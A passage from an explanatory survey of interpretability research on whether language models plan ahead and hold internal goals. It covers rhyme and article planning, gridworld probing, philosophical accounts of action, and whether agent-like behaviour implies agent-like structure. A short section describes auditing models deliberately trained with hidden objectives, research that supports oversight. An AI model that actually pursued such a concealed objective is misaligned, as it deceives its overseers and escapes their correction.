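| Nainani and colleagues | planning | not planning | not planning |

The definitions disagree about "an accountant" for a trivial reason. "Accountant" comes directly after "an", so there is no token in between that could change. Nainani and colleagues say their criteria work at any distance, including one token, so they probably did not intend to exclude this example. Without the second part of precursor influence, their definition would count it as planning too.

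The Austin example also shows a gap in their categories. They say that a model improvises a word if the word's features have an effect only just before the model writes it. The "Austin" feature has an effect earlier but doesn't shape the words leading up to "Austin", so this case is neither planning nor improvisation. Yet this kind of early retrieval may be very common.

### Code and grammar

Nainani and colleagues applied their test to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. They chose 60 short programming problems that its instruction-tuned version, which has extra training in following requests, could solve. They found planning in 13, improvisation in 11 and no clear answer in the other 36.

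In one of the 13, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Its solution began by sorting the digits, and a feature for "sort" was already active before the model wrote the first word, "digits". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with "max" instead, never sorted the list, and produced a program that failed its tests.

The base version of the model, without the extra training, solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On a problem that needed a formula for the tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20, ...), it had features for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign in a wrong one. It wrote the wrong formula, but when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, it wrote the correct one. A success after suppression is stronger evidence than a failure, because damaging a model can easily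 make it fail but is unlikely to make it succeed.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences like the one about the accountant. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", the middle two sometimes did, and only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote it in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. The smaller models' errors were not simply due to lacking the answer, since in a similar task they could work out that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

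The researchers then changed the features for the planned noun. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had been wrong. This worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models too, so those models seem to have the mechanism but use it unreliably. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. A model that writes "a" by default needs information about the noun only when it has to write "an" instead.

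A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature might directly promote the token "an" because the two often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the feature but froze all the others, so that only its direct effect remained. The effect was much weaker, and boosting the feature now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, including ones that promote the correct article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is less plausible for "is 1 dog".

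### Do open models plan their couplets?

Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues checked every prediction before the last word of this line, and none met both of their conditions. Some features responded to sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab", but the features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the final word, so the model selected its rhyme only when it got there.

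Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets and had the Qwen-3 models write the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. In the larger models, they found a circuit that needs little planning. Features that detect that the second line is about to end cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match.

They then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those of another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the altered line and the original one, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the earlier words in the altered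 line had not made that rhyme more likely.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and found implicit planning in all of them. They too removed the last word of the second line, but they also removed the whole first line, which contained the word to rhyme with. The models still completed the line with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words already in the line must have been leading towards it.

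The two results are less contradictory than they look. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place and continued to steer the model, and either the first line or the steering could supply the rhyme without help from the second line. Their test could therefore miss a weak effect that Maar and colleagues' test would detect. But shared subject matter may explain part of what Maar and colleagues found. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and a second line about darkness may lead to "light" without any plan.

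Maar and colleagues also found that all 23 models changed how often they wrote "a" or "an" when steered towards a different answer to a question. This is compatible with small Qwen-3 models never choosing "an" in the other study, because a model can change how often it uses each article before it can reliably choose the right one. Maar and colleagues tested whether the planned word has any influence on earlier words, while the other study also tested whether that influence is strong enough to get them right.

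### Where the plan is stored

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the planned words were active at the line break. The line break has no sound of its own, so if the rhyme depends on activity there, the model must have moved the information about sound to that position. Activity at the last word of the first line would be weaker evidence of planning, because that word carries information about its own sound whether or not the model is planning. A model could retrieve that information only once it needs a rhyme, as the Qwen-3 circuit does.

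Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for such activity in 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on two versions of a line, such as one ending in "silent doom" and the other in "silent dread". They then copied the activations at a single position from the second run into the first and checked whether the model now rhymed with "dread". After one successful swap at the last word, the model wrote that someone "heard a creaking bed".

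Swaps at the last word worked well in most models. Swaps at the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where swaps at the best layer redirected the rhyme 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break, but swaps there had almost no effect, so that information had little influence on the rhyme.

Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. Swapping only what these heads carried redirected the rhyme 57% of the time. They used just five pairs of lines, and the success rate at the best layer varied from 40% to 90% between pairs, so the figures are rough. Maar and colleagues independently found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

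Ma and Rui call the line break in Gemma-3-27B a "causally active planning site", but their experiment does not show that the model has chosen a word there. The model may have copied only the sound it needs to match, and may still pick the word at the end of the line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, researchers could suppress "rabbit" and get "habit", which ends in the same sound. Ma and Rui also measured only how the line ended, so they tested forward but not backward planning. Maar and colleagues come closer to showing backward planning in Gemma-2-9B. In four couplets, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the model's word preferences partway through the second line, for example "sun and rain" over "every trick".

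### Larger models

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeats the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model from Anthropic. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt the activation from both the original and the edited text, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations.

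The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But steering worked only about half the time, and some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The larger model may keep its plan in a different layer or spread it over several tokens.

Another possible explanation is that Opus 4.6 recalled the line from its training data. Before the researchers intervened, it completed the couplet with exactly the line that Lindsey and colleagues had published in 2025. A new couplet would be a better test.

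Hanna and Ameisen found that both forward and backward planning improved with size in the Qwen-3 family. The open models in these studies are much smaller than today's leading models, so planning may be more common in the leading models than the results for Qwen-3 and Gemma suggest.

### How the tests can go wrong

Each test depends on thresholds that researchers had to choose. In the code examples, Nainani and colleagues count a future token as encoded if it is among the $K = 10$ tokens that a feature promotes most. A feature fails if the token ranks eleventh, and every feature would pass if $K$ were the size of the whole vocabulary. Some features passed although the other nine tokens on their lists had nothing to do with the task. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied rhyme features by $-3$ to suppress them and by 7 to add them, values they found by trial and error. In another experiment, they steered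 models towards words such as "night" in simple children's stories. The larger models sometimes built a whole phrase around the word, but this depended on the steering strength.

Steering strong enough to turn the output into gibberish causes a worse problem, because it meets the criteria for precursor influence. These require only that some value of $\alpha$ changes the token under study, changes a later one and removes the planned one. In one programming problem, suppressing a feature for a minus sign made the model write stray lines of quotation marks, which technically met the criteria. Nainani and colleagues label such cases "can't say", but they have no fixed rule for when a text counts as broken. Interventions that produce a specific, sensible alternative avoid this problem, because random damage would seldom yield "a powerful habit". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified randomly chosen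 features, the models did not get better at choosing "an".

Nainani and colleagues also answer "can't say" when the planned word is already in the prompt, because a feature for that word may be active only because the model has read it. This precaution is reasonable, but it means the test can't confirm some of the clearest cases of planning, such as when a user asks for a line that ends in "rabbit" and the model writes towards that word.

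Some features that count as plans appear implausibly early. In the tetrahedral problem, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" in the formula to a feature in the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. Judging by its position in the prompt, "find" comes directly after the stock opening "Write a function to". A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "find" cannot depend on the words that follow, and would be the same if the problem were about prime numbers. Suppressing the feature did change the program, because every later position can draw on the activations at "find". But the feature cannot be a plan for the formula, because nothing in the prompt up to that point indicated which formula would be needed.

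Read literally, Hanna and Ameisen's definition has the same weakness, because it covers what a representation causes but not what causes the representation. It would help to also require that the representation depend on the task. Researchers could test this by changing the task and checking whether the supposed plan changes with it. The feature at "find" would fail this test, but the "rabbit" features pass a version of it, because features for rhyming sounds at the end of the first line activate them.

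### Does preparing a word amount to planning an outcome?

Under Bush and colleagues' three conditions, a system that plans must also evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. Neither definition for language models requires this. Under both, a model counts as planning if a future word influences the words before it, however the model chose that word.

Suppose a language model plays the stone game with five stones left and writes "I take two, leaving three". Suppose researchers also find that a feature for "three" is active before the model writes "two", and that suppressing it changes "two" to "one" and "three" to "four". The model then meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning. It may have worked through the opponent's replies and found that leaving three wins, or it may have memorised that three is a good number to leave. The experiment would give the same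 result in both cases, so their definition does not distinguish search from a lookup table.

There is some evidence that models keep track of alternatives, which they would need to do to compare them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "rabbit" and "habit" were active together. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a related result for models trained on path-finding problems with more than one correct route. Before a model answered, its activations held 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it would not take as about an unrelated decoy on short problems, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. This shows that the model represents other options, but not that it predicts where each would lead and chooses on that basis. The stronger feature may simply determine the output, as the stronger path does in the Sokoban network.

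The models in these studies also seem to use separate mechanisms to plan for different tasks. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma-2-9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise think that their models learn a different circuit for each task, starting with the tasks that matter most for predicting text. A model with separate circuits for articles and rhymes may have no circuit to use when the goal is unfamiliar, whereas a general planner could apply the same procedure it uses for other goals.

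Preparing a word can still be planning, at least in part. Words are a language model's actions, so when it writes "an" because "accountant" is coming, it chooses a present action in light of a future one. This meets part of the definition of planning, but the only consequence involved is whether the phrase will be grammatical. Writing the program that sorts digits comes closer to planning an outcome, because the word "sort" is a step towards a program that works. But the researchers ran the tests, and the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted whether its program would pass.

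Many outcomes don't depend on any particular word. Two characters in a story, for example, could reconcile through an apology, a letter or a shared meal. Jung and colleagues tried to influence such outcomes by steering the model OLMo-3.1-32B towards or away from events that change relationships. With stronger steering, the share of these events rose or fell as intended, but the writing got somewhat worse. Because they steered at every token, they may have influenced each event as the model wrote it rather than a plan made in advance. The same method failed on a Gemma model, although that model's activations had predicted coming events better than those of any other model in the study.

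In a better test, researchers would steer the model only once, before the story begins, then rule out the first way it reconciles the characters and check whether the characters still reconcile. If the model finds another way, it was preparing for the reconciliation and not just for the words "I'm sorry".

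## Can a goal be found inside a network?

If a model keeps steering a story towards a reconciliation by different routes, a natural explanation is that some internal state represents the reconciliation and causes the steering. Similarly, according to the causal theory of action, which Donald Davidson pioneered in 1963, people act intentionally when a desire for some end and a belief about how to achieve it together cause what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. Larry may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire would give him a reason to go, but he goes only for the haircut. Davidson's explanation is that the desire for a haircut caused the trip and the desire for soda did not.

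This theory is attractive for networks because it could settle questions that behaviour leaves open. A mouse that wants to eat some cheese and a mouse that wants to keep it from other mice may make the same moves. If each desire is a separate internal state, an experimenter can suppress one at a time and see which suppression stops the mouse. This suggests a simple definition in which a network has a goal if a feature representing an outcome causes outputs that bring that outcome about.

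### The right cause by the wrong route

Davidson himself described cases that defeat a definition like this. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement that would satisfy his desire, but he did not let go intentionally. In another case, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. Philosophers call these deviant causal chains.

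A network could meet the simple definition the way the climber does. Suppose a network steers a mouse, and one of its features is active when there is cheese on the left. Strong activity in this feature happens to overload a later layer, and the overloaded layer always outputs "left". The feature stands for cheese on the left, it causes the move, and the move gets the cheese. But if a wall blocks the way and a path is open around the right, the mouse runs into the wall.

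Experiments on networks can also create a deviant chain that the network never uses on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network with three hidden units. Only the third carries the input to the output, because the first is not connected to the output and the second is connected but dormant. Suppose the first and third units copy the input, the second stays at 0, and the output is the third unit plus twice the second. An input of 3 gives the units the values 3, 0 and 3, and an input of 5 gives them 5, 0 and 5.

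A researcher now runs the network on 3 and copies in activity from the other run, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The units become 4, 1 and 3, so the output is $3 + 2 \times 1 = 5$. It looks as if the researcher has found where the network stores its input, but the output changed only because of the second unit, which normally does nothing. The researcher can detect the mistake by removing the disconnected first unit from the direction. The second unit is 0 in both runs, so copying it alone has no effect.

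A feature can cause an output in an experiment without doing so when the network runs normally. Even if it does so normally, it may cause the output in the wrong way.

Some philosophers have tried to repair the definition by requiring the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require events to follow the person's plan, which excludes the pigs. Still others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber fails this requirement because his hands would have loosened just the same if the rope had been stickier. Harry Frankfurt proposed that a movement is an action if the person is guiding it as it happens. In his example, a driver coasting downhill is happy with the car's speed and direction. The driver may never touch the controls, but is still guiding the car if ready and able to correct it.

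The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution to the problem of deviant cases, and Davidson doubted that a complete analysis was possible. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that deviant cases are convincing because the person lacks control, and that philosophers should therefore define action by control instead of by its causes. He allows that guidance may itself consist of causal mechanisms, but denies that being caused by particular beliefs and desires is enough to make something an action.

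Guidance is a promising idea for a mechanistic definition, because a state-transition table includes the corrections a system would make but never has to. The simple definition could require that the feature cause different outputs when reaching the outcome requires them. The overloaded network fails this requirement at the wall. Someone would still have to decide how many obstacles a system must cope with, since even a person's guidance fails in some circumstances.

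### Training a classifier to recognise goals

Another approach is to give a classifier examples of goal-directed systems and let it find what they have in common. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried this with policies they had generated in different ways. Some policies were random. For others, they made up a reward at random and computed a policy that was nearly optimal for it. Their measure of goal-directedness is

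$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{optimised for a random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{chosen at random})}$$

The score is estimated by training a classifier on equal numbers of optimised and non-optimised policies. If the classifier gives a policy a probability of 0.8 of being optimised, the policy's score is $0.8/0.2 = 4$. Like the earlier behavioural scores, this score depends only on the policy. It also doesn't identify a goal, because a policy scores highly if it suits many rewards.

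In artificial environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue to whether a policy had been optimised was how often it stayed in the same state. Optimised policies did so less often and tended to visit states with more exits. Xu and Rivera also tried to distinguish policies optimised for sparse rewards, which only a few states or moves provide, from those optimised for rewards spread everywhere. They expected sparse rewards to produce more far-sighted policies, but their classifiers could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of policy in these environments.

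They then studied a language model's activations, treating training on fewer tokens as analogous to sparser rewards. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every token, and others from their errors on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier trained on these copies' activations then rated how sparsely other copies had been trained, using copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It correctly ranked the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token copies and then the every-token copies.

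This result shows that activations carry traces of how a model was trained, and that the traces are similar across two datasets. It is weak evidence about goals, because all the copies were trained to predict the text of a solution, and those trained on one token per text just got less feedback. Xu and Rivera raise a similar worry about their other experiments, that a classifier might measure how much training a policy has had.

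Their tests in a taxi simulation support that kind of doubt. The taxi has to pick up and deliver a passenger, and its policy lists an action for each of 500 states. The researchers took competent policies and changed 70 to 80 of the actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings should have fallen, but they stayed about the same. In another version, they swapped the actions in pairs, so that the taxi drove north instead of south and east instead of west. The taxi still stayed put wherever it had before, and again the ratings didn't change. A classifier can separate its training examples by any difference between them, and Xu and Rivera concluded that these classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays in one place rather than its goal.

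### Reading a task from the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard think that choosing better examples would not solve the problem. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between tasks. They then tested whether linear and non-linear classifiers could identify which task each network had learned from its raw weights. With enough networks to give a reliable result, neither kind of classifier did better than chance.

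Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. They explain this by multiple realisability, the idea that physically different systems can do the same thing. If very different weights can serve the same goal, no single pattern of weights corresponds to that goal.

A network with only two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second.

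| First weight | Second weight | Effect on the input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | multiplies it by 6 |
| −2 | −3 | multiplies it by 6 |
| 2 | −3 | multiplies it by −6 |
| −2 | 3 | multiplies it by −6 |

No weighted sum of the two weights separates the first two networks from the last two, so a linear classifier applied to the raw weights must fail. Multiplying the two weights together, however, shows what each network does. The same is true of larger linear networks. Multiplying their layers together gives a single set of weights that computes the same function, and two networks that compute the same function end up with the same set.

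The task may also be easy to recover by running the network. Each of Rajcic and Søgaard's networks had learned to separate one pair of clouds, so a researcher could give it points from both tasks and see which ones it sorts correctly. As long as the tasks need different dividing lines, the results should show which task the network learned. The weights therefore contain the information, and the experiment shows only that two kinds of classifier could not extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers might be the problem but think this unlikely because both kinds failed.

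Their result counts against a universal goal detector, trained on the weights of many networks and then applied to an unrelated one. It is weaker evidence against a detector for networks that share an origin. Xu and Rivera's copies all came from LLaMA-2-7B, so a direction in one copy's activations probably meant something similar in another's. The experiment also concerns tasks rather than goals, and a network that sorts points does not have to steer any outcome. For Filan, who wants to check for agency without running a program, the two-weight network is mildly encouraging, because multiplying the weights reveals the function. But most networks are not linear, and no such shortcut works for them.

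### A goal square in a language model

Arghal and colleagues studied a system that does have an outcome to reach. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid, with one token for each square. The model had to reach the goal square one move at a time. The map showed every square, so the model's mistakes could not come from missing information. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. All the model's moves were optimal on the open grids, compared with 66.6% in the mazes.

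In one version, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another grid, the key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, and the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not fully override this association.

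To find out what the model represented, the researchers recorded its activations just before it began to reason in writing and again just before it gave its first move. They trained a small neural network to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. This probe was right for about 70% of squares. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. On grids 11 squares wide, a linear probe was right for 39.1% of squares, compared with 75.7% for the neural network. The model may store the map in a non-linear form, or the neural network may compute part of the map itself.

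The researchers also tested whether moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid decoded from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% were. This fits Davidson's picture of someone who acts on a mistaken belief. But a grid with the goal shifted at random by a square or two would also make some wrong moves look right, so the figure needs to be compared with the rate for such grids. Overall, the decoded grids accounted for slightly fewer of the model's moves than the real grids did (82.5% against about 87%).

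Another probe predicted the next ten moves from the activations. It predicted them all at once so that it could not build a plan itself by working out each move from the last. Before the written reasoning, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. A probe that detected only the general direction of the goal could predict the same move five times and do far better than chance.

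After the written reasoning, the probes decoded the first move more accurately, at 66.5%, but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, and the agent and goal became harder to locate. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid to the next move. The model has not necessarily lost the goal, because the grid is still in its prompt and it can look up the goal's position there.

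The interventions mostly failed. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was on a different square. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens of the grid or the token just before the move. Replacing a single layer's activations had no effect, even at the tokens where the probes had found the map. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so that result provides little evidence about where the goal takes effect. The researchers leave the causal links as an open problem.

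### Locating a goal and having it

Even a successful intervention on the goal's position would not identify everything that makes up a goal. If the prompt told the model to stay away from the goal square, the model would still need to represent where the square was, and a probe might find that representation just as easily. In Davidson's terms, this representation supplies a belief, but a goal also needs something that functions as a desire.

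The useless key shows the same gap. The text of every grid with the key included its position, but when there was no door, the model left the key alone in 83% of runs. A probe that found the key's position in every run without a door would not explain why the model picked up the key in 17% of them.

Researchers could look for the goal by giving the model the same grid with two instructions, one to reach a square and one to avoid it. The square's position is the same in both runs, so any difference in the activations is a candidate for the goal. They could then copy that difference from one run to the other and see whether the model switches between approaching and avoiding the square, including when a wall forces it to take a detour. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, the activity that marks a target also steers planned paths towards it, so the network's map and its preferences partly overlap.

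### Planted objectives

The sceptics' arguments matter most when someone suspects that a model has a hidden objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, study this by auditing a model deliberately trained to have one. Xu and Rivera faced the problem that there are few agreed examples of goal-directed systems against which to check a method. Planting an objective avoids this problem because the researchers know what an auditor should find.

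The method also avoids part of the objection from multiple realisability. An auditor only has to find what drives the network being audited, using any combination of activations, weights and test prompts that works, and doesn't need a pattern that marks the same objective in every network. Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that the auditor is still only finding a description that fits. That reply is less convincing if the auditor identifies the objective without being told it and the description then predicts the model's behaviour in situations the auditor hasn't seen.

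How the auditor finds the objective matters for a mechanistic definition. Finding it in the training data would reveal the model's history, and an admission from the model would be behavioural evidence. To show that the objective can be found inside the network, researchers would need to compare auditors with and without access to the activations, and show that the model uses the internal state the auditors found. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests for a similar purpose, to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal.

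A planted objective is still a favourable case, because researchers choose one they can describe in a sentence and train the model towards it. An objective that arises by accident may have no short description, and may be spread across habits such as the attraction to keys.

### Goals that depend on the surroundings

Some goals may not be entirely inside a system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They argue that the mouse is directed towards cheese even though nothing inside it stands for cheese as such, so a goal depends partly on the environment.

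Suppose an identical mouse lives where the yellow things are lemons. The two mice have the same state-transition table, but on this view one is looking for cheese and the other for lemons. The internal description is better for predicting what they will do somewhere new. For example, if someone puts a yellow sponge in the maze, both mice will run to it. The external description is better for explaining why the search was useful where each mouse learned it, and for working out what each mouse will eat.

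In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea place the source of goal-directedness outside the system. They call a system goal-directed if it returns to its path after a disturbance and can find that path from different starting points. They say a larger external structure guides it as it does so. A dung beetle leaving a dung pile, for example, uses polarised light from the sky to keep its course over stones and through grass. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could not find their way. Nobody could predict a beetle's direction by studying only its brain.

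But the light doesn't make the beetle leave the pile, and Babcock and McShea agree that the beetle's internal mechanisms are needed to explain how it responds. Their definition also makes a rock falling down a well minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom. They reserve the term "agent" for systems that contain both the guiding structure and the part it guides. A swimmer who heads away from shore to escape noisy children is acting as an agent, while one carried out by a rip current is not. This definition of agency excludes the rock, in line with the usual view, but the rock still counts as minimally goal-directed.

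A language model in a grid resembles the beetle in one way, because the position of the goal square comes from the prompt, not the weights. The weights can still contain a way of using whatever position the prompt gives.

### Progress towards a goal in mice

Research on mice gives reason to be careful about what to look for inside a network. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) trained 13 mice to collect water from four places in a small maze, in a fixed, repeating order. Each new task changed the places but kept the same four-step loop. On the first round of a new task, experienced mice went straight from the fourth place back to the first more often than expected by chance, which showed that they had learned the loop.

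The researchers recorded neurons in the frontal cortex of seven of the mice. They measured progress as a fraction of the time between one reward and the next, so halfway through a nine-second trip counts the same as halfway through a fifteen-second one. About 74% of the neurons responded to a particular stage of progress, wherever the next reward was. For example, a neuron might fire shortly before the mouse reached any reward. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that mice can reach a goal without representing it explicitly, and that researchers who probe for specific goals may be looking for something that isn't there.

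The same study gives a reason to doubt that reading. Many of the neurons that tracked progress also had a fixed relation to a particular place. One might fire whenever the mouse was three rewards past a certain corner, whatever route it had taken since. In a loop of four rewards, that is also one reward before the mouse returns to the corner. Together, these neurons carried information about the whole route ahead. Their activity helped predict the mouse's choices up to tens of seconds later, even after the researchers allowed for its previous ten rounds.

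The mice therefore represented where they were going in the combined activity of many neurons, not in a single "goal" cell. A probe for progress alone would find a signal that looks the same for every destination, and a probe for the next reward's position might miss how the brain links that position to the rest of the route. The evidence so far is only correlational. El-Gaby and colleagues suggest activating chosen groups of these neurons with light, which should make a mouse more likely to visit a particular place at a particular point in the task, long after the light has gone off.

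## Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

Looking for goals inside one network after another would be easier if a system's behaviour revealed how it must be built. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture. He doesn't consider the question well specified, because both terms still need definitions, and part of the challenge is to choose definitions that make the answer a useful yes. The answer would be trivially yes if agent-like behaviour were defined as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce.

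### What agent-like structure would include

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, has set out a more specific version, known as the agent structure problem. He wants a proof that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process. An ordinary thermostat is not robust enough to qualify, but one commenter suggests that a thermostat would be if it could keep a room warm while a hostile civilisation tried to cool it.

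Wentworth defines a search process as a part that takes in a problem, returns a plan, and has no other contact with the rest of the system. The world model is a separate store of information that the search can query. The search program for the stone game nearly has such a part, because someone can change its test for a win without changing the rest of the program. Wentworth gives no credit for a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts.

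Alex Altair, who led a small team working on the problem in 2024, adds a representation of the system's values. He imagines scoring every program from 0 to 1 for how much of this structure it has. He hopes for a theorem that would give the lowest structure score a program could have, based on its length, its running time and its performance across many environments. The environments must vary because if they were all mazes without loops, a program could always get out by following the left-hand wall, without a model or a plan. The team did not find such a theorem, and Altair says a disproof would be equally exciting.

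### The lookup table

The obvious counterexample is a lookup table, because for any program that performs well, some table lists the same actions after the same observations. Suppose a system receives one yes-or-no observation at a time and has to act after 100 of them. The table needs a row for each possible history:

$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

If the system must also act after every shorter history, the table needs about twice as many rows. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. Even at one bit per row, it could hold only about one of every $8 \times 10^{16}$ rows.

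Altair therefore suggests considering only programs below a certain length. A short program that performs well in many situations must exploit some regularity in them. For example, a table for adding two ten-digit numbers has $10^{20}$ entries, but the method taught in school takes a few lines. *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* makes a similar point about machine learning, where memory and training data are limited. A system that matches new situations to stored ones will fail when a fairly small number of examples isn't enough to work out a good response. But a program for addition is not an agent, so a limit on length shows that a program has some structure without showing that the structure is agent-like.

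Garrabrant does not accept the table as a counterexample, because something had to produce it. Even if each row lists one of only two actions, there are $2^{1.3 \times 10^{30}}$ possible tables, and almost all of them are useless. Whoever found a good one may have needed an agent-like architecture to search for it. A program that prints every possible table does not remove the need to search, because someone still has to pick out the good one. Garrabrant's longer conjecture is that the architecture must be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to someone's attention.

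Like Kenton and colleagues' definition, this credits the process that created a system, and that process can be evolution. The Sphex wasp repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, so any modelling or searching behind the routine happened as its ancestors evolved. Garrabrant wants a definition broad enough to include that, though he suspects that evolution can't get much beyond such wasps without producing animals that search for themselves. The longer conjecture is more plausible than the original question but less useful to someone who has only the table, because the planner that wrote it may no longer exist to fill in a missing row.

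### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) made an early attempt to prove that a successful system needs a model. Their regulator acts to keep an outcome $Z$ steady, where $Z$ depends on the state $S$ of the regulated system and on the regulator's action $R$. They assume that each state occurs with a fixed probability, and they call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They conclude that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so that $R = h(S)$ for some mapping $h$. They count such a regulator as a model of the system.

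The proof starts from the assumption that, in some state, an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 2. If outcome 1 happens 70% of the time overall and outcome 2 happens 30% of the time, the entropy is 0.88 bits. By aiming for outcome 1 more often in that state, the regulator could change the split to 80% and 20% and lower the entropy to 0.72 bits, so it was not optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state, and if several actions lead to that outcome, choosing among them at random is a needless complication.

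*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* objects that this is a rather silly notion of a model, because a regulator that merely copies its input counts as a model of the system, however complex the system is. The proof also lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state, so it never has to infer that state from evidence. And since the mapping describes only what the regulator does, a lookup table from states to actions satisfies the theorem as well as any other program. Conant and Ashby allow that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Virgo and colleagues add that artificial life researchers have built many simple lifelike systems that do their tasks with no apparent model.

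### When limited memory forces a model

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* also proves a stronger result for a system that receives information in two stages and has to store something in between. In the earlier example of the persistent bit and its 80% sensor, the system could take two readings and store something, with no restriction on what it stores. It then learns the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the bit is 1, and it should buy the ticket if the probability that the bit is 1 is higher than the price.

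| Readings | Probability that the bit is 1 | Buy at 0.3? | Buy at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.06 | no | no |
| one of each | 0.5 | yes | no |
| 1 and 1 | 0.94 | yes | yes |

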